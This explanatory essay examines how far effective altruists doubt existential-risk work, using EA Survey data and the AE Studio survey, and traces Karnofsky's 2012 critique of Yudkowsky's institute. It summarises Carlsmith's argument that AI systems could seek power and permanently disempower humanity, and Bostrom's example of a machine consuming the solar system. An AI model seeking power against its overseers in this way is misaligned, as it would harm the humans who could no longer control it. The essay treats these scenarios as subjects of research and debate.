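# Doubts about existential-risk work within effective altruism, and the standing of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky

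## What are effective altruism, existential risk and the rationalist community?

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement of people who do this. Philosophers at Oxford and charity researchers in the United States started the movement in the late 2000s, focusing mostly on global poverty. Its members now also work on animal welfare and on preventing catastrophes that could kill or permanently cripple humanity, above all those caused by pandemics or advanced artificial intelligence.

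The public now associates effective altruism mainly with preventing catastrophe. In autumn 2026, an AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said that effective altruists and the closely related rationalists share a conviction that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. At the time, many in the Trump administration were accusing effective altruists of feeding exaggerated fears about AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit* (2025), however, says that many people in the movement disagree with longtermism, the philosophy usually used to justify that priority, and that nobody has to accept it to take part. The Centre promotes the movement as a whole and has an interest in making it look broad, so its statement can't establish how many members disagree.

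### The idea and the causes

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, divides effective altruism into a research project, which works out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project, which uses the findings to improve the world. "Good" means, as a first approximation, wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. MacAskill left out any duty to give a particular amount, partly because 80 percent of the movement's leaders opposed including a sacrifice in the definition in a 2015 survey. He also left out any list of causes, so someone who concludes after honest work that mosquito nets do more good than AI research is as much an effective altruist as someone who concludes the reverse.

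Members usually compare problems by asking how large each one is, how much extra effort could help (its tractability) and how few other people are working on it (its neglectedness). *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's main website, applies these tests to several causes. In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a child's life with insecticide-treated nets costs about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one life. In animal welfare, nearly 10 billion land animals pass through American factory farms each year, yet campaigns against factory farming receive about $97 million a year, compared with around $5 billion for pet shelters. On catastrophic risks, the United States spends some $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and about $280 billion on counterterrorism. Only a few thousand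 researchers work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making the systems more powerful.

These causes rest on very different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test nets by giving them to some villages and not to others, but nobody can run a trial on human extinction. MacAskill uses the chance of extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question that needs other methods. Effective altruists disagree about how far to trust those methods.

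### Several beginnings

The philosophical root of effective altruism is much older than the movement. In November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were destitute, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay on what people in rich countries owed them. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medicine are bad, and argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Singer then argues that neither distance nor the presence of other possible helpers weakens the obligation. It follows that a person who buys new clothes just to look well dressed, when the money could have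 gone to famine relief, does something wrong rather than merely missing a chance to be generous. MacAskill's later definition of effective altruism is much milder.

GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and tried in their spare time to find out where to donate. Charities published little that was useful, and private foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made the search a full-time project, according to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018).

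Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had applied Singer's view to his own life. *History of effective altruism*, on the movement's own discussion site, the EA Forum, records his calculation that if he lived as modestly as a student throughout an academic career, his donations could cure around 42,000 people of blindness, at roughly £24 each. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with MacAskill and Bernadette Young, for people who would pledge a substantial share of their income, now usually at least 10 percent. By Giving What We Can's own count, 64 people joined within a year and pledged a total of $21 million.

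In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers. The two Oxford projects wanted to hire paid staff and needed a parent legal entity, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The EA Forum history notes that they had not meant the Centre to have a public presence, but the name spread to the whole movement. Also in 2011, GiveWell began advising Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz on their new foundation, Good Ventures. In *Our History*, Coefficient Giving, a major funder of EA causes long known as Open Philanthropy, traces its origins to this collaboration. In 2012, 80,000 Hours helped to set up Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for global health.

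### Existential risk and longtermism

Concern about human extinction had a separate origin, years before effective altruism had a name. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), a New York Times best-seller, brought the case for worrying about advanced AI to a wide readership.

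The term "existential risk" comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. On Bostrom's account, a brutal world regime would qualify if humanity could never escape it, but not if it lasted ten years, because humanity could recover. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe to avoid is extinction that comes too early.

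In 2002, Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by likelihood, as a starting point for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans, came fourth.

Longtermism, a term MacAskill proposed in 2017, is the view that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, or one of the most important. The usual argument for it is that people who live later matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that what we do today can predictably affect how their lives go.

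Longtermism and existential-risk work often go together, but a person can support either without the other. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who gives no weight to future generations could still support spending a great deal to prevent it. A longtermist might work on political institutions or moral values that could last for centuries, rather than on preventing extinction.

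### The argument about AI

Within EA, "AI risk" usually means existential risk from advanced AI, as opposed to lost jobs or biased decisions. The argument for taking it seriously exists in many versions. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, writes as a critic and takes as his target a version by Joe Carlsmith, which he describes as a leading one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote it for Open Philanthropy. In slightly condensed form it runs:

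1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would get them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
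4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion as a threshold.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power to these systems, and that loss is an existential catastrophe.

The argument that AI poses an existential risk relies heavily on the idea of an instrumental incentive. Whatever goal a planning system has, more power will usually help it reach that goal, so a system could seek power without any malice towards people. In Bostrom's example from 2002, a machine given a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Carlsmith contrasts a capable power-seeking system, which would work against the people who wanted to stop it, with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

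Each claim is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all of them are true is the product of the separate probabilities. Carlsmith counts six claims because he separates the loss of power from the judgement that it would be a catastrophe. Someone who gave each of the six a 60 percent chance would get an overall probability of just under 5 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 74 percent. So people can agree that every claim is more likely than not and still differ greatly in how alarmed they are. When he published the report in April 2021, Carlsmith put the probability that all six would be true by 2070 at about 5 percent, though he called this estimate highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

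### The rationalist community

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and he now thinks it almost certainly will unless governments halt its development.

The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, first on the group blog Overcoming Bias and then on the website LessWrong. Its members aim to think better by noticing their own biases, holding beliefs with the confidence that the evidence supports, and making decisions accordingly. This aim doesn't commit them to helping anyone, whereas effective altruism by definition involves wanting to do good.

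The two movements also have different institutions. EA has the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and its own forum, and several of these developed in Oxford. The rationalists have LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, and their social centre is Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky's MIRI has historically been closer to the rationalists than to the Oxford charities.

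Still, many people belong to both communities, and the EA Forum history describes the rationality community as one of EA's precursors. Staff from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality attended the first EA Summit in 2013, alongside people from GiveWell and Giving What We Can. MacAskill records that Nate Soares of MIRI was among the leaders who endorsed the definition of EA that the Centre for Effective Altruism settled on. A person can belong to EA without having read Yudkowsky, let alone agreeing with him, though the overlap makes it easy to attribute one community's opinions to the other.

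### Three kinds of doubt

"Many effective altruists doubt AI risk" can mean at least three things.

Some doubters think an AI catastrophe is improbable. They reject one or more steps of the argument for it, or think its supporters haven't justified their confidence in those steps. Thorstad, for instance, questions how well mathematical theorems about power-seeking support the argument. But whether a probability is low enough to ignore depends on the stakes. A 5% chance is low for rain but appallingly high for a plane crash. A longtermist might think even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe is enough to put AI first, so doubt about the probability does not by itself settle where the money should go.

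Other members accept that the danger is real but still put their money or careers elsewhere. For example, a donor with $5,500 to give might accept Carlsmith's original 5 percent estimate of the risk. GiveWell estimates that this sum would save about one child's life if spent on mosquito nets. Nobody can say with comparable confidence how much it would change the risk, so the donor buys nets. This donor's doubt is about tractability. Others make the same choice because they think AI safety already has enough money, or because they give less weight to people who don't yet exist.

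The remaining group accepts that existential-risk work is a priority and rejects only Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. It includes Carlsmith, whose estimate is a little over 10 percent. The 80,000 Hours profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, also fits here, since it gives the problem the organisation's highest priority rating while describing the empirical evidence as "far from definitive". The EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page links to several essays that disagree with him, including *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. People in this group may argue with Yudkowsky constantly and sharply, but they do not doubt existential-risk work, and counting them as doubters would greatly overstate dissent in the movement.

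## How many effective altruists doubt that existential risk comes first?

In a survey of about 3,000 effective altruists in late 2022, between about 37% and 62% did not put existential risk first. The lower figure counts people who rated some other cause above every existential-risk cause. The upper figure adds those who rated existential risk equal to a cause such as global health. Few members want to stop the work altogether. When about 600 people were asked a year later to divide up the movement's resources, at most about one in ten would have given AI risk nothing.

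Most of this evidence comes from the EA Survey, an online questionnaire for anyone who identifies with the movement, however loosely. The first one took place in 2014, according to the EA Forum's page on the *Effective Altruism Survey*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, now runs it every year or two.

### The 2024 survey

At the end of 2024, about 1,850 people rated a list of causes on a five-point scale. The lowest rating meant that a cause should get no resources, the middle rating meant that it should get significant resources but less than the top priorities, and the highest meant that it should be the top priority. People could give any number of causes the same rating.

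About 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health that highly, Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest for Rethink Priorities. Slightly more gave AI risk the highest rating (35%, against 30% for global health). Biosecurity, which is largely about preventing pandemics, received one of the two highest ratings from 62% of respondents, but only 15% gave it the highest. More people gave animal welfare the highest rating (21%), but more also rated it low. Climate change and mental health were rated much lower overall.

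About three in ten respondents placed AI risk below the two highest levels, and nearly two-thirds did not call it the top priority. Responses for global health were much the same, though effective altruists don't doubt that malaria kills children. A lower rating for AI risk therefore does not necessarily mean that a respondent doubts the risk is real.

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents what percentage of EA's resources should go to each of four groups of causes. This is a better test than ratings, which let people call everything important. On average, respondents gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, which explicitly included global catastrophic risks, 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to everything else. These add up to nearly 106% because Rethink Priorities averaged each group separately over the people who answered for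 it. Scaled to a total of 100%, the longtermist share is about a third.

Answers varied a great deal for every group of causes. Each group had a few respondents who would have given it all the money and some who would have given it none. An average of a third therefore doesn't mean that everyone wanted to give a third, but neither were members simply split between giving everything and giving nothing.

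No full survey followed in 2025, so these two-year-old figures are the latest published for the whole movement. AI has advanced quickly since then, and members may well have continued their decade-long shift towards prioritising AI risk.

### How AI risk caught up

In 2015, when the survey first asked for ratings like these, global poverty was far ahead of every other cause. It still led in 2019. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series* by Rethink Charity, which ran the survey at the time, 62% of respondents rated global poverty a top or near-top priority, and no other cause reached half. Climate change received slightly more top ratings than AI risk that year.

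The average ratings of AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily since 2015. By 2022 global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity were rated about equally. Between 2022 and 2024 only the ratings of AI risk and animal welfare rose, while climate change and mental health fell to their lowest average ratings since they were added to the list.

Some of this shift came from people changing their minds. In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Rethink Charity found that 57% of the switchers had left global poverty, and that just over half had moved towards the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic risks.

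The mix of people answering changed as well. Those who called themselves highly or considerably engaged in EA made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022, and such people favour AI risk. That alone would have raised AI risk's average, but it can't be the whole explanation, because support also grew among the less engaged. People who disliked the movement's direction may also have left it, and they would be missing from a survey of those who remain. In 2019, a mismatch over causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for having become less interested in EA over the previous year.

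Survey results depend on the form of the question almost as much as on the date. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, global poverty was the most popular single cause, but when people had to choose one broad area, the long-term future and catastrophic risks came first with 41%. The results differed because supporters of existential-risk work split their top ratings among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, which the broad option combined. Of those who had given AI risk a top rating, 85% chose the long-term future when they had to pick one area, as did 46% of those who had given climate change a top rating. Among global poverty's supporters, 87% stayed with global poverty.

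The same thing happened in a supplementary survey of about 600 people, which ran from December 2023 to January 2024. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, give the average division of resources:

| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

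Global health has the largest share of any single cause. But AI and the other existential risks together have 39.2%, well above global health and well above the 23.8% for animals. Either "effective altruists put global health first" or "effective altruists put existential risk first" would be a fair headline for this table, depending on whether the writer adds the second and fourth rows together. (Movement leaders polled in 2019 had wanted a larger share for AI than these members did.)

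Elsey and Moss also estimated that about half of people would give global health their largest share, or an equal largest one, and that 37% would do the same for AI risk.

### Longtermism, and causes that tie for first place

The 2022 survey is older but more useful for counting doubters, because it reports how many respondents most favoured each kind of cause. It also covered views on longtermism.

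The statement on longtermism made the strong claim that our effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. Elsey and Moss report that 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. Somewhat agreeing and somewhat disagreeing were each more common than choosing the middle answer. When Rethink Priorities repeated the question in 2024, answers again split into two groups, and average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

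In 2020, 68.5% agreed with an earlier statement of longtermism and 17.7% disagreed. The later statement was new in 2022, so the difference between the results does not show that support collapsed in two years. Somebody can care a great deal about the distant future without thinking that it outweighs everything else.

Agreement with longtermism fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while support for AI risk rose. One reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would class AI as a longtermist cause when so many members expect dangerous AI within ten years. David Moss, who works on the survey at Rethink Priorities, thought the question reasonable but replied that concern about AI and support for longtermist causes still go together. People who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes as those who rated it low. In the 2022 data, agreement with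 longtermism had a correlation of 0.46 with favouring longtermist over neartermist causes, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in that preference. Many members could therefore be worried about AI for the sake of people alive today.

"Longtermist" and "neartermist" are therefore loose labels. In the 2022 analysis, the longtermist causes were AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear risk, other existential risks and other work on the long-term future. The neartermist causes were global poverty, mental health and other near-term work. Animal welfare, climate change, movement building and research into which causes matter most belonged to neither group.

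Elsey and Moss identified each respondent's highest rating, even if it was only a four out of five, and checked which causes had received it. A longtermist cause received the highest rating from 63.6% of respondents, and a neartermist cause from 46.8%. Both figures include the 26% who gave their highest rating to both kinds, so 38% gave it to a longtermist cause but no neartermist one, and 21% did the reverse. The remaining 16% most favoured something outside both groups, such as animal welfare.

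The 21% and the 16% make up the 37% who rated some other cause above all existential-risk work. Adding the 26% with ties brings the total to about 62% (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding).

Both figures probably understate the doubters slightly. The list had five longtermist causes and three neartermist ones, so existential risk had more chances to receive someone's highest rating. The four groups also cover everyone, so the 38% must include anyone who tied AI risk with animal welfare, and they don't put existential risk first either. But it would be odd to call the 26% sceptics, because giving both AI risk and malaria five out of five is very different from thinking that the worry about AI is mistaken.

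### The engagement gap

Averages for the whole movement conceal a large difference between its more and less involved members. Rethink Priorities asks people to place themselves on a five-point scale of engagement and counts the top two levels as high. In the 2022 survey, existential risk was much further ahead among the highly engaged, and slightly behind among everyone else:

| Gave their highest rating to | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
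|---|---|---|
| A longtermist cause only | 47% | 26% |
| A neartermist cause only | 13% | 31% |
| Both, or neither | 40% | 43% |

The 2024 survey shows the same pattern. Highly engaged respondents would have given 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. The gap was wider for near-term causes that help people, to which the highly engaged would have given 29.6% and the less engaged 45.8%. The highly engaged would also have given slightly more to animals. Ballan notes that engagement predicted people's priorities far better than gender or any other demographic characteristic.

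Highly engaged effective altruists lean towards existential risk, but even they would have spent about three-fifths of the money on something other than longtermist causes.

The gap has several possible explanations. People may be persuaded to prioritise existential risk as they read and talk about it more, and in 2019 the highly engaged were more likely to have switched causes. Those who weren't persuaded may have drifted away from the movement. The measure of engagement may also explain part of the gap, because Rethink Priorities describes its highest level as helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation. In the comments under the report by Elsey and Moss, a reader called Grayden objected that someone with a career in global health outside those organisations will count as less engaged, however committed they are. Moss agreed that engagement was not the same as commitment,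 but also found that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which requires no job in the movement, leaned towards longtermist causes more than those who hadn't.

Separating these explanations would require tracking the same people for years, including those who leave. Whichever explanation is right, the gap affects the count of doubters, because nobody knows how engaged the whole movement is. Respondents select themselves, and Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take part. If so, its surveys understate doubt about existential risk.

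This error can be estimated roughly from the table. About 55% of respondents in 2022 were highly engaged. Suppose that the true share in the movement is only 25%, and that the respondents in each group are typical of it. The proportion who gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause would then fall from 38% to about 31%, and the proportion who gave it only to a neartermist cause would rise from 21% to about 27%. Existential risk would still be slightly ahead. Neartermist causes would overtake it only if fewer than about 13% of members were highly engaged. That is possible if the movement includes everyone who has read a book on effective altruism and donates to GiveWell's charities, but hardly possible if it includes only people who go to meetings.

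### Lukewarm or divided?

One survey of committed members produced very different results. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who were spending more than five hours a week on a particular cause. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 45% of them disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, while about 25% agreed. Respondents were more evenly divided on whether the shift towards longtermism had been good for the movement, but they leaned slightly negative. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk.

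AE Studio concluded that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism". Moss disagreed, and the two sides argued at length in the EA Forum comments.

Moss thought the movement was divided rather than lukewarm. Both can produce the same average, since the result is in the middle of the scale whether everyone answers "neither agree nor disagree" or half agree and half disagree. Most members of a lukewarm movement could accept a little more or a little less existential-risk work, but in a divided one any change will please one camp and annoy the other. Answers to Rethink Priorities' question on longtermism had formed two peaks. Answers to AE Studio's questions formed a single peak, slightly towards the negative side, and AE Studio's researchers said that they would have written "divided" if they had seen two.

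AE Studio's first explanation for the disagreement does not fit the EA Survey's results. It was that nearly all of AE Studio's respondents were active in a cause, whereas the EA Survey also includes people with much looser ties. But the EA Survey's most active respondents are the keenest on existential risk, so a more active sample should favour it more. Moss looked separately at more than 500 people who worked for EA organisations and about 800 who were doing direct work on a cause, and both groups put AI risk and biosecurity first.

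The wording is a more plausible explanation. "Promising" is vague, and a respondent can apply it to every cause on a list. Moss suggested that it might also favour young causes with room to grow. That could help to explain the result for animal welfare, but not the one for global health, which is long established as a cause. Someone who personally puts existential risk first might still not want the movement to have a "primary focus" at all. People who are enthusiastic about reducing existential risk might also think that the movement handled its shift in that direction badly.

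AE Studio's survey of effective altruists also missed some of the people most devoted to AI risk, because it covered only those who were not doing technical alignment work. Technical alignment researchers had a separate questionnaire, which ran at the same time. The company's account of its highly engaged respondents doesn't address this gap. When a reader raised the overlap between the two groups, AE Studio replied that its main results held up when it filtered the data in different ways, but filtering can't add people who never answered the questionnaire.

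The respondents' donations suggest that the sample leaned towards animals too. AE Studio let each eligible respondent choose where it would donate $40, and published the choices. Of the 164 choices by effective altruists, 81 were groups or funds that work for animals, and 22 were the Long-Term Future Fund or one of two biosecurity programmes. Thirty-one people (19%) chose the Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of animals in nature, although members surveyed in the EA Survey's supplement a few months earlier had wanted to give wild animals about 5% of resources on average. A $40 donation is a crude guide to anyone's priorities, and no organisation devoted purely to AI safety appears among the choices. Still, it is hard to believe that half of all active effective altruists would pick an animal charity.

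This also casts doubt on AE Studio's finding that effective altruists misjudge one another. Its respondents rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 for promise on average, but expected the community to rate it 4.43. They also expected far more support for longtermism than they expressed. AE Studio took this as a sign that the community misjudged its own views. But the respondents may have been right about the community and not typical of it. Their predictions were closer to the EA Survey's results than their own opinions were.

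The two sides moved closer together. Moss accepted that at least a significant minority of members thought the movement had gone too far towards AI and longtermism. AE Studio said it would trust Rethink Priorities' results more for deciding how to allocate resources, because they came from a larger sample and more precise questions. It also changed the finding's heading on the EA Forum to say that effective altruists "are not collectively aligned" about longtermism, though the LessWrong version still says "lukewarm".

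Moss has the stronger argument about priorities. The EA Survey has many times more respondents, and its pattern holds for every measure of involvement that Moss tried. AE Studio's result still supports the narrower claim that, among active members outside technical AI work, fewer would make longtermist causes the movement's main focus than wouldn't.

### Priority and belief

All these figures measure what people would fund or which principles they accept. The published results include almost nothing on how likely members think an AI catastrophe is, so we can't tell from them how many doubters consider the danger itself far-fetched.

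Nobody can infer from the ratings how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. A person might rate AI risk low because they find the whole argument silly, or because they accept the danger but still prefer to donate to mosquito nets, and someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely might still rate it high.

Answers to questions about general principles offer some clues to what divides members. In 2022, 66% of respondents were comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of success and a high impact, and 19% were not. But only 37% endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even if this made them more likely to achieve nothing, while 41% rejected it. Risk neutrality here means treating a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives as being as good as saving one life for certain. 27% agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other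 non-biological beings, and 43% disagreed.

Elsey and Moss found that people who accepted one of these ideas tended to accept the others, and longtermism as well. Together, the four ideas predicted fairly well whether someone would favour longtermist causes over neartermist ones. They correlated especially with support for work on AI risk, and much less with support for biosecurity or nuclear security. So someone who dislikes long shots can favour preventing pandemics, where the threat is familiar, and still be reluctant to pay for AI safety.

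In the discussion below the report, Moss said that the split between the two groups of causes probably reflected attitudes to evidence more than how much people cared about the future. Agreement with longtermism and comfort with low-probability projects predicted which causes people favored about equally well. If Moss is right, many members who rank existential risk lower do so because they distrust speculative projects, and a better argument for the moral importance of future people would not change their minds. However, Moss was interpreting correlations, and Rethink Priorities did not ask people directly for their reasons.

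The surveys also don't measure how many people think catastrophe is more likely than not. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) calls them a loud minority. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has attended the movement's conferences since 2017, writes that one wing of AI safety puts the chance that AI wipes out all of humanity above 50%, but that this wing speaks neither for most of AI safety nor for the rest of EA. Olvera also suspects that more people in this wing privately believe the chance is smaller than say so, and that they express certainty to spur others to act. Olvera bases this on many conversations with people in the field, and the EA Survey has no figures that could confirm or refute it.

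## Why did early effective altruists doubt AI risk, and what changed?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, left the fullest record of early doubt about AI risk within effective altruism. He wrote at length in 2012 about why he would not recommend donating to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and in 2016 about why he had become an advocate of work on AI risk. His early doubts were largely about the people making the argument, who had few expert supporters, few accomplishments and great confidence in their own reasoning. He changed his mind mainly because he concluded that AI researchers had no strong rebuttal to the argument.

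Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007 from people who admired Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), written while he was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, he recalls finding the subject fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that it would not automatically share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's views, and he assumed the experts had good reasons. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he still didn't think the Institute was a good place to send money.

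### The 2012 critique

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky answered them on LessWrong with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. As he understood the Institute's argument, someone would eventually build a machine far more intelligent than any human, and it would reshape the world to suit its goal and no one could stop it. The goal therefore had to be "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what people want, and someone had to develop a theory of Friendliness before the machine existed.

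Karnofsky thought that a supposedly Friendly machine would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe at over 90% once someone switched it on, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. The designers might have written down their values wrongly, or correctly but without foreseeing where they led. The machine's picture of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after the machine had started changing things. Complex plans usually fail without trial and error, which this plan did not allow.

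Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, largely agreed. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he added further ways in which a Friendly design could fail. But he answered that not trying would be worse, because an AI built without such care would almost certainly be unfriendly. Karnofsky's objection is a poor reason to worry less about AI, since anyone who expects even the most careful designers to destroy the world must think AI is very dangerous. It counts against the Institute's plan only if there is a safer way to build powerful AI.

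### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build tools rather than agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky believed that almost all software worked like this and that superhuman AI probably could too. People could then use a superhuman tool to study how to make agents safe. He argued that the Institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on Friendly agents.

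Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a tool good enough to solve really hard problems would be much less transparent than Google Maps. It might recommend a DNA sequence that codes for a cancer-curing protein, and nobody could check that the protein would fold as predicted. He also argued that telling the system to give people accurate, understandable predictions would create new problems, and he borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

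He also denied that software normally waits for human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Muehlhauser added that teams have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

About a decade later, members were still arguing over who had been right. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an EA Forum discussion, one commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another thought AI was plainly heading towards the agents MIRI had feared.

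The second commenter was right about the direction. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they build them largely for the reason Muehlhauser gave. But Karnofsky was partly right too, because systems that mostly answered questions came first, and researchers had years to experiment on them before agents became common.

### A long chain and a weak organisation

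Karnofsky also objected that the Institute's scenario depended on many things happening together, including, it seemed, a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine that surpassed people at everything. If specialised programs improved gradually, they might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

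Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI didn't depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds but should start now because it may take a long time. This version is much easier to believe, but it is a weaker argument for funding the Institute because it shows only that somebody should study AI risk. A donor would still need evidence that the Institute was good at it.

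Karnofsky saw little such evidence. The Institute had published a lot but had never clearly answered his main objections. It had few impressive endorsements and seemed reluctant to test itself by trying something outsiders could judge. Its staff and supporters appeared to think they were unusually rational, partly because of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he thought they did not prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their writer could play. The 2009 theft of $118,803 from the Institute, whose budget that year was $541,080, also troubled him.

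Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He admitted that the Institute's leaders had often run it irrationally, that its arguments were often vague and that it hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. Two former employees had taken the money. The Institute had since won court judgments against both, recovered several thousand dollars and tightened its financial controls.

Many of the Institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected that reasoning and noted that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the Institute did too. But he called reducing existential risk a "relatively high-potential cause" and said that GiveWell would investigate it. He advised donors who were set on the cause to put their money in a fund for other organisations to use later. The most famous early critique of AI risk work from inside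 the movement was therefore aimed mainly at one organisation and its plan, and Karnofsky never claimed that the danger was imaginary.

### The 2015 conference

The dispute reached a much larger audience in August 2015, when Vox journalist Dylan Matthews wrote about EA Global, the movement's main conference, which he had just attended at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Matthews knew effective altruism mostly through people who took well-paid jobs so they could donate to global health charities. The website NextBillion (2015) republished his article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*.

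Several people at the conference had told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with human extinction. They reasoned from Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^52 human lives, which meant that even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction would save more people, on average, than any programme against poverty. Matthews replied that the same logic could justify almost anything. He imagined a wizard who demands $10 to cast a spell that will prevent extinction. Anyone who accepts the reasoning ought to pay, however unlikely it is that the wizard is telling the truth, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Ball (2021) reprinted the wizard passage with approval in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*.

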